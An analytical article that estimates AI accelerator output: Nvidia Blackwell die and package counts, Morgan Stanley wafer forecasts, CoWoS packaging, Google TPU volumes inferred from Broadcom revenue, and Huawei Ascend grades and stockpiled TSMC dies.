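In October 2025, Huang showed a slide with totals of 4 million Hopper GPUs and 6 million Blackwell GPUs, both excluding China. Small text on the slide read "Blackwell and Rubin are 2 GPUs per chip". Epoch AI concludes that Huang was counting dies, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell packages. Hopper has one die per package, so the two totals weren't comparable as counts of accelerators. Counting each of the 6 million as a B200 would give 13.6 million H100e instead of 6.8 million.

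Product names can cause the same error. Nvidia sells most Blackwells in the NVL72, a server rack with 72 packages and therefore 144 dies. The NVL144, a rack for Rubin, the next generation, also holds 72 packages. In *2026 Outlook*, Morgan Stanley's analysts Chan, Yen and colleagues (2026) calculate that 10 gigawatts would power about 45,000 of these racks and 3.27 million Rubin chips, which is 72 per rack. Multiplying the number of racks by 144 would double the count.

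Epoch AI's revenue-based model gives 2.54 million Blackwells through October 2025, made up of 1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s. That is about 5.1 million dies, 15% below Huang's figure of 6 million. Rounding doesn't explain a gap this large, and Epoch AI adds that the chief executive of a public company would be more likely to round sales down than up.

Epoch AI suggests that the model may count some Blackwell revenue as Hopper revenue, since the model's Hopper total was 300,000 above Huang's. Those extra Hoppers represent roughly $8 billion. Reassigning that revenue to Blackwell, at the model's average price of about $39,000, would add some 200,000 Blackwells, less than half the shortfall. Nvidia's fairly specific comments on earnings calls limit how much more revenue could be reassigned.

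The assumed mix of Blackwell products could also be wrong. The model prices every unit as a GB200 or GB300, the versions that Nvidia combines with its own CPU, usually in racks. Standalone B200s and B300s cost slightly less, and the weaker B100 costs even less. If Nvidia sold many of these, the same revenue would correspond to more accelerators. Total computing power would rise by a smaller percentage than the number of accelerators, because the GB versions are rated 10% higher than the standalone chips.

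The remaining possibility is that the assumed prices are too high in general. Epoch AI uses $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200 and $38,000 to $49,000 for a GB300. At the middle of those ranges, 2.54 million units would bring in about $100 billion. At the bottom, the same revenue would mean 2.87 million units, or 5.7 million dies, which rounds to 6 million. Lower prices alone could therefore explain the gap, but only if Nvidia sold both products at the lowest prices in those ranges.

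Some evidence supports lower prices. Huang said in 2024 that a B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000, and analysts at HSBC put the GB200 at $30,000 to $35,000 per accelerator. Applying a profit margin of 75% to 80% to the manufacturing cost gives only $25,000 to $32,000, although Epoch AI considers that method less credible. Prices near the bottom of the range, with some misassigned Hopper revenue, seem the most likely explanation for the difference of about a million H100e, which Epoch AI leaves unresolved.

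IFP independently estimates that Nvidia sold 2.97 million Blackwells in its fiscal year to January 2026. This does not confirm Huang's figure of 3 million, because IFP's period ends three months after Huang's cutoff and its estimate assumes an average price of about $45,800. Epoch AI's lower prices would give a higher total for the same revenue.

### What kind of wafer did Morgan Stanley count?

In February 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* (2025) reported a Morgan Stanley projection that Nvidia would use 535,000 wafers that year, including 220,000 for the B200. The article attributed the large number to the size of Nvidia's compute dies. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA to Consume 77% of Silicon Wafers Dedicated to AI Accelerators* (2025) described the same projection as a count of silicon wafers. Readers of either article would probably take the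 220,000 to be logic wafers.

The table converts 220,000 wafers into B200s under both interpretations, assuming that 92% of packages work. It uses Chan and colleagues' figure of 14 packages per CoWoS wafer for the B300, which has the same number of dies and HBM stacks as the B200.

| Assumption | Packages per wafer | Working B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers, 80% die yield | 24 | 4.9 million |
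| Logic wafers, 60% die yield | 18 | 3.6 million |
| CoWoS wafers | 14 | 2.8 million |

If these were logic wafers, Nvidia would have made 2 to 3.3 million more B200s than the 1.6 million Epoch AI estimates it had sold by October. Even 2.8 million is well above Epoch AI's estimate, but the forecast came before much of the year's production. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Nvidia had significantly accelerated its move from the B200 to the B300, which would have reduced B200 output. The 2.8 million figure is close to Huang's total for the two products together. It also fits better with the projection TechPowerUp reported at the time, of more than 2 million Blackwells for the year.

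This test is weaker than it looks because it depends on die yield. Morgan Stanley's later forecast for 2026 assigns 433,000 logic wafers to 5.46 million B300s, or about 25 good dies per wafer, a yield of only 42%. At that yield, 220,000 logic wafers would also give about 2.8 million B200s, so volume could not distinguish the two interpretations.

Price is better evidence. Tom's Hardware gives the B200's wafer revenue as $5.84 billion, or about $26,500 for each of the 220,000 wafers. Epoch AI uses $16,000 to $20,000 for a 4 nm logic wafer, and Chan and colleagues use $21,945. TSMC was unlikely to charge so much more for B200 wafers than for wafers of other chips made on the same process.

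The layout of the later forecast suggests where the high price came from. It lists CoWoS wafers and logic wafers separately:

| Product, 2026 forecast | CoWoS wafers | Packages per CoWoS wafer | Accelerators | Logic wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 390,000 | 14 | 5.46 million | 433,000 |
| Rubin | 260,000 | 8 | 2.08 million | 165,000 |
| H200 | 75,000 | 27 | 2.03 million | 57,000 |

Chan and colleagues multiply CoWoS wafers by packages per wafer to get the number of accelerators, then work out how many logic wafers those accelerators need. They calculate revenue from the logic wafers. The B300's revenue is $9.51 billion, which is $21,945 per logic wafer but about $24,400 per CoWoS wafer. Dividing the B200's revenue by CoWoS wafers would also inflate its wafer price.

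The February projection's totals, $14.57 billion and 688,000 wafers, are consistent with either logic wafers or CoWoS wafers. They average about $21,200 per wafer, which is a believable price for a logic wafer. But revenue per CoWoS wafer differs by product and is only about $16,600 for the H200, so a mixture of Hopper and Blackwell could easily average $21,200 too.

The February projection allocates 85,000 wafers to Google, which is also the 2025 CoWoS allocation that Chan and colleagues give for Broadcom, Google's chip-design partner. This evidence is indirect, but together with the price it makes CoWoS wafers the much more likely meaning of "wafers" in the projection.

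The low die yield that Morgan Stanley assumes does not affect its accelerator count, because the calculation starts from packaging. If 70% of B300 dies were sellable instead of 42%, Nvidia would need about 260,000 logic wafers instead of 433,000, which would change TSMC's wafer revenue but not the forecast of 5.46 million B300s.

### Nvidia's packaging wafers in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025, or 59% of the global supply. It starts with accelerators sold, adds those in inventory or still in production, and divides:

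CoWoS wafers = units ÷ (packages per CoWoS wafer × packaging yield)

Epoch AI estimates the number of packages per wafer by laying out the compute dies and HBM stacks, with 11 × 11 mm for each stack, to estimate the size of the interposer, and then counting how many interposers fit on a 300 mm wafer. A rough version of this calculation comes close to Morgan Stanley's numbers. Two 850 mm² dies and eight stacks cover about 2,670 mm², and the formula for candidate dies gives 13 or 14 rectangles of that size per wafer. For an H200, which has one die and six stacks, the formula gives about 29, compared with Morgan Stanley's 27. These counts are slightly too high because a real interposer also needs space between the parts.

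The same model estimates Nvidia's share of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025 at 7.4%, or about 280,000 wafers, which is lower than its estimate of Nvidia's CoWoS wafers. If the 535,000 wafers in Morgan Stanley's February projection were logic wafers, they would be nearly twice Epoch AI's logic wafer estimate.

Other analysts' CoWoS estimates are close. Kuo put Nvidia's 2025 orders at TSMC at about 370,000 wafers and disputed rumours that Nvidia had cut them. Chan and colleagues estimate 425,000 wafers, with 390,000 at TSMC and 35,000 at Amkor, another packaging company. For 2024, Epoch AI estimates 187,000 wafers and JP Morgan 192,000. Epoch AI also checked its annual figures for the four chip designers it tracks against SemiWiki, TrendForce, Global Semi Research and GFHK.

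Estimates based on supply-chain contacts may share the same informants, so their agreement isn't strong evidence. Epoch AI's estimate agrees with them too, and that is stronger evidence because it starts from Nvidia's revenue. But it can't settle the dispute over Blackwell sales, because a modest error in the assumed number of Hoppers or unfinished chips could account for the missing 460,000 Blackwells. At 14 packages per wafer and a packaging yield of 92%, those Blackwells would need only about 36,000 CoWoS wafers, less than a tenth of Nvidia's total.

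The two wafer counts also differ because of timing. A die waiting for packaging has used logic wafer capacity but no CoWoS capacity or HBM, and Epoch AI records it that way. When Nvidia builds up a die bank, its logic count rises before its CoWoS count. Comparing the two counts in a single quarter could therefore make die yield look lower than it is.

### Rubin needs more room

Rubin also has two compute dies of about 850 mm² and eight HBM stacks, but its package is larger. *AI Supply Chain* (Chan, Yen and colleagues, 2026) forecasts eight Rubin packages per CoWoS wafer, compared with 14 for the B300. This difference corresponds to an interposer about 40% larger under the formula for candidate dies. The larger area alone would reduce the count from 14 to 10, and the rest of the drop comes from the wafer's edge, where larger rectangles waste more space.

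An analyst who kept using 14 accelerators per CoWoS wafer would turn the 260,000 wafers forecast for Rubin in 2026 into 3.64 million accelerators instead of 2.08 million. A fixed ratio of logic wafers to CoWoS wafers doesn't work either, because the same forecast has 1.1 logic wafers per CoWoS wafer for the B300 but only about 0.6 for Rubin.

An earlier Morgan Stanley forecast fits these packaging rates. GMT8 Press' *Morgan Stanley AI Supply Chain Tracking* reports that the bank expected Nvidia to get about 5.4 million chips from 510,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, including 2.4 million Rubins. At eight per wafer, the Rubins would take 300,000 wafers, leaving 210,000 for the other 3 million chips, or about 14 chips per wafer.

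The number of CoWoS wafers has been harder to predict than the number of packages on each. SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025) reported in July that Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to need 595,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026, including those processed outside TSMC. By January 2026 the bank had raised its forecast by 47%, to 875,000. According to Chan and colleagues, 150,000 of those wafers are for Nvidia products other than Rubin, including the Vera CPU. Counting those 150,000 as Rubin wafers would add 1.2 million accelerators that are not in the forecast.

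## Google TPUs: inferring volume from spending and packaging

Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it makes, and no executive has given a total like Huang's for Hopper. Broadcom, a US chip company, turns Google's architecture into a physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, has begun doing similar work for some newer TPUs. Broadcom reports its TPU sales together with sales of other customers' chips, and Google reports its purchases only as part of capital spending.

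SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that Google now sells TPUs outright as well as renting them through its cloud. Production estimates therefore don't show how much compute Google has for itself.

Analysts infer the number of TPUs either from what Google pays Broadcom or from the packaging capacity reserved for the chips. Die yield affects the first estimate only through the cost of a chip, and it affects the second only if there are too few good dies to fill that capacity.

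### Spare rows, but no lower grade

A TPU does most of its arithmetic in a few large systolic arrays. Patel and Kostovic (2023), in *TPUv5e*, argued that Google could not harvest its dies because the arrays were so large and Google had no lower-grade product that could use imperfect dies. They gave this as one reason Google preferred smaller dies. The TPU v5e's die was about 325 mm². At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, about 72% of dies that size would be perfect, compared with 44% for Nvidia's GH100.

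That account is out of date for Ironwood (TPU v7), which Google introduced in 2025. *Ironwood*, a conference presentation by Google engineers Jouppi and Lakshmanamurthy (2025), lists "logic repair to improve yield" among the chip's features. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026) explains that Google added a redundant row to the matrix unit, much as memory makers add spare rows to their chips. If one row is faulty, the chip can presumably use the spare instead, which keeps the array at its full 256 × 256 size. A repaired Ironwood would then perform exactly like a perfect one, whereas every H100 has twelve units disabled.

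Google has not said how many dies need this repair or what share of them it can use. A rough calculation suggests that the spare row alone helps less than Nvidia's harvesting does. Jon Peddie Research gives Ironwood's die size as 700 mm², but does not make clear whether that is one of its two compute dies or both together. If it is one die, the defect density is 0.1 per square centimetre, and the two matrix units on each die cover 30% of its area, about 50% of dies would be perfect. If each matrix unit could tolerate one defect, the usable share would rise only to 61%, because most defects would land elsewhere on the die. Spares in the on-chip memory would raise it further.

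A Google patent, *Yield improvements for three-dimensionally stacked neural network accelerators* (Nowatzyk and Temam, 2025), is even weaker evidence about the chips in use. It deals with dies stacked on top of each other, while Ironwood's compute dies sit side by side.

Analysts give every chip of a generation the same rating because there is no sign of a lower grade. Google rates Ironwood at 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Epoch AI counts each one as 2.3 H100e. According to Jouppi and colleagues, Ironwood's built-in checks have found defective chips in data centers that had passed every other test, and Google takes them out of service for repair. Google doesn't publish the failure rate, so estimates of delivered chips include the defective ones.

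### From Broadcom's revenue to a number of TPUs

Epoch AI's model divides Google's estimated spending by an estimated price:

TPUs = (Broadcom's AI revenue × custom-chip share × Google's share) ÷ average price

Broadcom reports quarterly revenue from AI semiconductors, a category that includes networking chips. Its executives have said that custom accelerators make up 65% to 70% of that revenue. In its 2024 fiscal year, AI revenue was $12.2 billion, so custom accelerators brought in $8 billion to $8.5 billion. The main customers for these accelerators were Google and Meta. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom that year, which leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

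For 2025, AI revenue of $20 billion implies about $13 billion from custom chips. Epoch AI attributes roughly 90% of that, or $12 billion, to Google. As a check, it increases the 2024 figure by 75%, the growth in Google's capital spending, and gets $12 billion to $13 billion. Other analysts' estimates range from $11 billion to $13 billion. Google's total spending on TPUs is therefore one of the firmer numbers in the model.

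The price is harder. Broadcom doesn't publish it, so Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to make, adding up the logic dies, HBM, packaging and other parts such as circuit boards and power delivery. It then adds Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − margin)

Epoch AI thinks Broadcom's margin on custom chips is likely 60%, and could plausibly be 50% to 65%. At 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. In early 2024, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said the custom-chip business could earn margins similar to the whole company's, then around 75%. In 2025 Broadcom consistently described custom-chip margins as lower than that, and UBS estimated 55%. When an analyst suggested 45% to 50% in early 2026, Tan firmly disagreed, and Epoch AI takes his reply to mean 60% to 65%.

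| TPU | Production cost | Median price to Google |
|---|---|---|
| v5e | $950–$1,400 | $2,700 |
| v5p | $2,300–$2,900 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–$1,900 | $4,100 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | $4,600–$5,500 | $12,000 |

Epoch AI puts the v7's price between $9,800 and $14,700. The Information, a technology news site, reported $12,000, and one analyst estimated $13,000. Another research firm, whose prices for three older TPUs closely match Epoch AI's, put the v7 at $8,000. With a production cost of $5,000, that price would leave Broadcom a margin of 37.5%, well below the range that Tan rejected as too low. The $8,000 figure is therefore hard to believe unless the chip costs much less to make than Epoch AI thinks.

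The final step is to divide spending among TPU generations. Epoch AI's sources say that Google's suppliers switch from one TPU to the next quickly, with little overlap, although a cheaper inference chip and a larger training chip may be in production together. The timing of these switches affects estimates of computing power more than estimates of the number of chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI (2026) revised its production mix and margins after advice from experts. Google's estimated spending hardly changed, and the estimated number of TPUs rose by 5%, but their combined computing power rose by 36%, mainly because the new version assumes that advanced chips arrived sooner.

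### The estimate for early 2026

Epoch AI bases its TPU estimate for the first quarter of 2026 on Broadcom's forecast of $10.7 billion in AI revenue for the fiscal quarter that began in February. It subtracts 40% for networking and assigns 85% of the rest to Google, which gives $5.46 billion. Its model converts this into 441,000 TPUs for the calendar quarter, with a 90% interval of 261,000 to 628,000. About 310,000 of them are v7s, equal to roughly 720,000 H100e, and the other 131,000 are v6es.

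These steps are not quite consistent. At Epoch AI's median prices, the chips in that mix cost about $9,700 each on average, so $5.46 billion should buy about 565,000 TPUs. Part of the gap is due to timing, because January falls in Broadcom's previous fiscal quarter, when AI revenue was probably lower. But timing would explain the whole gap only if Google had spent about $1.9 billion in that earlier quarter, compared with its 2025 average of $3 billion. The model may also have used higher prices or a different mix. The estimate of 565,000 is still within the published interval, which is a reason to use the interval and not the median alone.

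An estimate that starts from Broadcom also leaves out the TPUs that Google buys through MediaTek. This omission hardly mattered in 2025, but it will grow as MediaTek's production increases.

### Die yield against Broadcom's margin

How much die yield affects the v7's cost depends on the logic dies' share of that cost. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies made up 13% of component spending on Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon accelerators in the last quarter of 2025, and memory 63%. But Nvidia accounts for most of that spending, so the shares mainly describe Blackwell.

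This rough cost breakdown for the v7 starts from Epoch AI's component prices. A wafer holds about 72 candidate dies of 700 mm², allowing for the unusable edge. At $19,000 for a 3 nm wafer and a die yield of 70%, two good dies cost about $780, including an allowance for dies lost in packaging. The v7 has as much HBM as Nvidia's B200, whose memory costs about $2,900. Packaging costs around $800 if 15 packages share a $12,000 CoWoS wafer. Another $500 for the remaining parts brings the total to about $5,000, within Epoch AI's range of $4,600 to $5,500.

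Logic is therefore about 16% of the cost. If die yield falls, only that part becomes more expensive:

new cost ÷ old cost = 1 + logic share × (old yield ÷ new yield − 1)

The table applies this to $12 billion of spending, assuming that Google buys only v7s and that Broadcom keeps the same percentage margin when its costs change. A 58% margin on a cost of $5,000 reproduces Epoch AI's median price.

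| Die yield | Broadcom's margin | Production cost | Price | TPUs for $12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 58% | $5,000 | $11,900 | 1.01 million |
| 85% | 58% | $4,860 | $11,600 | 1.04 million |
| 50% | 58% | $5,310 | $12,600 | 0.95 million |
| 35% | 58% | $5,780 | $13,800 | 0.87 million |
| 70% | 50% | $5,000 | $10,000 | 1.20 million |
| 70% | 65% | $5,000 | $14,300 | 0.84 million |

Varying die yield across Epoch AI's range of 50% to 85% changes the estimated number of TPUs by about 9%, while varying Broadcom's margin across its range changes it by 43%. Halving the yield from 70% to 35% reduces the count by only 13%, whereas it would halve an estimate that starts from wafers. If the 700 mm² figure covers both compute dies, logic costs about half as much, and halving the yield reduces the count by about 7%.

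The table may still exaggerate the effect of yield, because Broadcom does not have to pass changes in its costs on to Google. When Tan defended the company's margins in 2026, he attributed them partly to better yields. If Google had agreed a fixed price, better yields would raise Broadcom's profit, and Google's spending would buy the same number of chips. With a reliable report of the price, analysts can estimate volume from spending without knowing die yield. They need the cost model because such reports are rare, but when one is available, as with The Information's report of $12,000 for the v7, it is better evidence than any assumption about defects.

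### Counting packages instead

JPMorgan estimates TPU supply from packaging capacity. Deep News' *JPMorgan Raises TPU Forecast Again on CoWoS Capacity Support* (2026) reports that the bank expected Broadcom to receive 230,000 CoWoS wafers in 2026 and MediaTek 18,000. The bank forecast 3.7 million TPUs for the year. Dividing the TPUs by the combined 248,000 wafers gives about 15 per wafer.

The v7's layout is consistent with that ratio. Its two 700 mm² dies and eight HBM stacks cover about 2,370 mm², and 15 or 16 rectangles of that size fit on a wafer. As with Nvidia's packages, the true number is probably slightly lower.

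But Broadcom doesn't use all its packaging for Google. HSBC expects Google to provide 78% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2026, and Epoch AI assumed 85% for the spring. If Google's share of the wafers is similar, only about 197,000 to 214,000 of the 248,000 are for TPUs. Getting 3.7 million TPUs from those would take 17 to 19 packages per wafer, more than the v7's size allows, so many of the chips would have to be smaller. At 15 per wafer, they would make only 3.0 to 3.2 million. The ratio of 15 comes from dividing one forecast by another, so it shouldn't serve as a specification of the chip.

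Some TPUs are smaller. According to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*, the eighth generation has two chips: the TPU 8t, designed with Broadcom for training, and the TPU 8i, designed with MediaTek for inference. The 8t has two compute dies and eight HBM stacks, and the 8i has one compute die and six stacks. Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* puts MediaTek's TPU shipments at about 400,000 in 2026. Dividing that by JPMorgan's 18,000 wafers gives about 22 TPUs per wafer. Chip names don't reliably show which company supplies a chip, since Counterpoint Research lists a "v8t" among MediaTek's products.

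The ratio also changes over time. For 2027, JPMorgan forecast 405,000 wafers and 5 million TPUs, or only about 12 TPUs per wafer. Applying the 2026 ratio to the 2027 wafers would overshoot the bank's TPU forecast by more than a million. Larger packages, more wafers for Broadcom's other customers, or chips packaged in late 2027 but shipped in 2028 could each explain the drop.

This calculation doesn't use die yield, but TSMC must still make enough dies. If all 3.7 million TPUs were v7s, they would need about 150,000 logic wafers at a die yield of 70% and about 210,000 at 50%. Epoch AI's estimates of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2025 add up to nearly 1.3 million wafers, so Google would need 12% to 17% of a year's production at that rate. At the lower yield, TSMC might have trouble fitting in Google's order alongside those of its other customers.

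### Where the two methods disagree

Epoch AI also calculates how much packaging its estimated TPU sales required. For 2025 it gets 81,000 CoWoS wafers, about 13% of the world's supply. Global Semi Research independently estimates around 80,000, and JPMorgan estimates 96,000. Epoch AI and JPMorgan differ more for 2024, with estimates of 51,000 and 70,000 wafers respectively.

Epoch AI points out that JPMorgan counts wafers for Broadcom, which may include chips for Meta and others. Revenue gives a rough idea of how much of the gap these other chips explain. Customers other than Google provided about 12% of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue in 2024 and perhaps 10% in 2025. If these customers' share of packaging matched their share of revenue, they would account for some 8,000 of the 19,000 missing wafers in 2024 and nearly 10,000 of the 15,000 in 2025. Their chips might need more packaging per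 dollar of revenue, which would explain more of the gap.

Some of the remainder could be unfinished TPUs. Epoch AI adds inventory to its Nvidia estimates but not to Google's, because TPUs still in production don't appear on Google's balance sheet. It says this probably understates Google's use of components. When production is growing fast, noticeably more wafers can enter packaging in a year than were used for the chips sold that year.

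The methods also imply very different paths through 2026. If Google received 441,000 TPUs in the first quarter, it would need an average of almost 1.1 million in each of the other three to reach JPMorgan's 3.7 million for the year. That is possible, since Ironwood production was still increasing and TSMC was adding packaging capacity. But four quarters at the top of Epoch AI's interval would total only 2.5 million.

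Other forecasts for 2026 spread across this range. TrendForce, in *Google Led TPU Innovation with Patent Spike*, expected TPU shipments to grow by more than 40%. Fubon Research, according to Wccftech, predicted fewer TPUs than most analysts did because CoWoS capacity was short. Peddie, in *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling*, reports that forecasts had risen from about 2 million to about 4 million. The highest figure, about 4.3 million, comes from *DRAM Demand to Surge 27%, TPU Shipments May Exceed 35M Units*, a short item on an investment website and the least reliable of these sources. A range of 3 to 4 million is reasonable, and the lower half deserves more weight than it gets in headlines, because several of the higher forecasts depend on how much packaging capacity Broadcom's other customers leave for Google.

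### Intel's packaging and the TPUs after 2026

JPMorgan reported in January 2026 that all TPUs used CoWoS-S, as Nvidia's Hopper did, and that TSMC was unlikely to expand its CoWoS-S capacity. Outside packaging companies were making slow progress towards qualifying for the work. Google's suppliers have therefore considered Intel's EMIB-T packaging, which connects dies through small silicon bridges embedded in the package's base. JPMorgan expected EMIB-T to handle only small numbers of TPUs in 2027, so its yield doesn't affect the 2026 estimates.

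Packaging yield could matter a great deal in 2028. Counterpoint Research forecasts nearly 5 million TPUs from MediaTek that year, but only if TSMC provides enough CoWoS capacity and EMIB-T reaches an adequate yield for a chip codenamed Humufish. Neither Intel nor Google has published that yield. If all 5 million TPUs used EMIB-T and the forecast assumed a packaging yield of 97%, a yield of 80% would reduce output from the same parts to about 4.1 million. If each package held six HBM stacks, as the 8i does, the additional failures would destroy more than 5 million stacks.

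An estimate based on spending would also be more sensitive to packaging yield than to die yield, because the memory in a failed package is lost too. With the v7's cost breakdown, a fall in packaging yield from 97% to 80% would raise the production cost by about 19%. If the supplier passed that increase on to Google, the same spending would buy 16% fewer TPUs, a bigger reduction than halving the die yield would cause.

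A count of CoWoS wafers would miss TPUs packaged by Intel. An analyst would have to estimate Intel's output separately, using a different yield, and CoWoS forecasts for TPUs already differ widely. JPMorgan forecast 55,000 wafers for MediaTek in 2027, while TrendForce (2025) cites a report in Taiwan's Economic Daily News that MediaTek might negotiate for more than 150,000. At 20 packages per wafer, the difference is about 1.9 million TPUs.

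Google's reported plans explain why it might need Intel despite the risk. Tom's Hardware reports Fubon's claim that Google intends to order 12 to 15 million TPUs in 2028, when its ninth generation will have four compute dies in each package. Peddie's figure for that year is 7 million, and the investment website's is more than 35 million. The larger package makes these totals harder to compare with today's because each TPU will use more packaging capacity and, presumably, count for more H100e.

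## Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C: stockpiled TSMC dies and SMIC wafers

Huawei publishes no sales figures for its Ascend accelerators, and analysts have no revenue figure comparable to Broadcom's AI revenue. Some have instead tried to count the dies Huawei could get, so errors in the die yield they assume can directly affect their estimates. TSMC made millions of dies for Huawei's front companies, in breach of US export controls, and Huawei stockpiled those it couldn't use immediately. SMIC makes additional dies in Shanghai, at a much lower yield. Published estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to 805,000 Ascends, and the lowest probably leaves out the TSMC dies.

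### The 910B's grades

The Ascend 910B, which appeared in 2022, has one compute die. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* describes photographs of the die, which measures 21.32 × 31.22 mm (about 666 mm²) and has 25 cores for AI arithmetic. The newer 910C joins two such dies in one package.

The 910B is easy to confuse with a model of Huawei's original Ascend 910, from 2019, that was called the "910 B", with a space. The original 910 used a different, smaller die, with 32 cores and an area of 456 mm². CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculates that 120 of those older dies fit on a wafer. About 80 of the 910B's dies fit, so using the older figure for the 910B would overstate the number of candidate dies by half.

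CSET collected the 910B's specifications from Huawei's technical documents and from documentation for servers that use the chip. Ratings are in trillions of 16-bit operations per second (TFLOP/s).

| Grade | Active cores (of 25) | Clock speed | Rating (TFLOP/s) | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910B1, original | 25 | about 1.84 GHz | 400 | 0.40 |
| 910B1, revised | 24 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
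| 910B2 | 24 (assumed) | 1.8 GHz | 376 (calculated) | 0.38 |
| 910B3 | 20 | 1.8 GHz | 313 | 0.32 |
| 910B4 | 20 | 1.65 GHz | 280 | 0.28 |

The ratings follow a simple formula that CSET worked out:

rating in TFLOP/s = 8,704 × active cores × clock speed in GHz ÷ 1,000

CSET used the formula to catch an error in Huawei's documents, which listed the 910B3 with the same number of cores and clock speed as the 910B4 but a higher rating. The original 910B1's clock speed in the table also comes from the formula. The table's figure of 24 active cores for the 910B2 is an assumption. With 24 cores at 1.8 GHz, the formula gives the rating of 376.

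Photographs show that the 910B die is larger than the 2019 chip's but has only 25 cores instead of 32, so Huawei removed seven cores in the design. CSET had suggested that Huawei either kept a 32-core die and had to switch off the many cores that SMIC's process spoiled, or designed a smaller die to get more from each wafer, but the photographs fit neither explanation. The further drop from 25 to 20 active cores in the cheaper grades looks like ordinary harvesting. Huawei also lowered the 910B1's requirement from 25 cores to 24, which suggests that dies with all 25 cores working were too scarce to support a product.

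Most sources rate the 910C at 780 to 800 TFLOP/s, about twice the 910B1's rating. Two of the weaker dies, with 20 cores each at 1.8 GHz, would reach only 626 TFLOP/s, so Huawei can't use them in the 910C without lowering its rating. Before the 910C was widely available, CSET found documents that first listed 50 cores for it and later 24, and concluded that Huawei had scaled the chip back to the 910B's level. The ratings published since then suggest that the 50-core version is closer to what Huawei shipped.

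### What the grades do to estimates of computing power

Analysts don't know how many 910Bs of each grade Huawei sold. Epoch AI therefore lets the 910B's rating vary from 280 to 400 TFLOP/s in its model and doubles it for 8-bit arithmetic, so each chip counts as 0.28 to 0.40 H100e. The 400,000 910Bs it estimates for 2024 would total between 113,000 and 162,000 H100e, depending on the grade assumed. Its central estimate is 140,000 H100e, out of 180,000 for all Ascends that year.

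The 910B's grades hardly affect the total for 2025, because most of that year's computing power comes from the 910C. Epoch AI's figure of 200,000 910Bs for 2025 would provide between 57,000 and 81,000 H100e, depending on their grade, out of a total of about 530,000.

Even for 2024, the full range is too wide to be a margin of error, because the average could reach either end only if Huawei had sold a single grade. Low yields would move the average towards the 20-core versions. If every 910B sold in 2024 had been a 910B3, together they would have equalled about 127,000 H100e.

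The 910C's value is less certain than its narrow range of ratings suggests. Huawei hasn't published an 8-bit rating for it, so Epoch AI assumes one about twice the 16-bit figure, and its totals imply about 0.77 H100e per chip. In practice the 910C may do worse. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly found that it delivers about 60% of an H100's performance when running models, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. (CSIS is a think tank in Washington.)

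### TSMC's die bank

TSMC stopped making Ascends in 2020, when US rules cut Huawei off. Huawei later got around the ban by ordering through other companies. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* names two little-known Chinese chip designers, Sophgo and PowerAir, as the intermediaries. The scheme came to light when TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, identified a TSMC-made die. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* reports that TSMC then stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any link to Huawei.

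Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the number at more than 2.9 million.

Packaging reduces what Huawei can make from them. CSIS's industry sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived it, a much lower share than Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's H100:

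910Cs = dies ÷ 2 × 0.75

The 2 million dies would therefore make 750,000 working 910Cs, and 2.9 million would make about 1.09 million. At 0.77 H100e each, that is roughly 580,000 or 840,000 H100e. CSIS says the 2 million dies are enough for a million 910Cs, but that figure doesn't account for CSIS's own packaging yield.

These conversions assume both counts refer to working dies, and CSIS treats all 2 million as usable. If the officials got their count by multiplying TSMC's wafers by the candidate dies on each, the number of usable dies would be much lower. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, only about half of dies this size are free of defects, although harvesting would save some of the rest.

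Epoch AI reports that a teardown of a 910C found TSMC-made logic dies inside, and it describes the chip as having two dies of about 665 mm². This contradicts Tom's Hardware's earlier *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, which argues that TSMC made only the older 456 mm² die, that SMIC makes all the dies for the 910B and 910C, and that the 910C has a single compute die. If the article were right, the die bank could not have produced any 910Cs.

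### Could the die bank have supplied every Ascend?

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. They estimate that 653,000 of the 2025 chips were 910Cs. Epoch AI reports that SemiAnalysis put 2024 shipments of the 910C at about 50,000. The table shows how many dies those shipments would have required, using CSIS's 75% for the 910C and generously assuming that Huawei lost no 910Bs in packaging.

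| Year | 910Bs | 910Cs | Dies in shipped chips | Dies used, with packaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 457,000 | 50,000 | 557,000 | 590,000 |
| 2025 | 152,000 | 653,000 | 1,458,000 | 1,893,000 |
| Both | 609,000 | 703,000 | 2,015,000 | 2,483,000 |

A stockpile of 2.9 million dies could have supplied every Ascend in both years, with some 400,000 left over. Even if a quarter of 910Bs had also failed in packaging, Huawei would have needed only 2.7 million dies. With a stockpile of 2 million, CSIS's figure, Huawei would have needed about 480,000 more dies from SMIC, even without those 910B failures.

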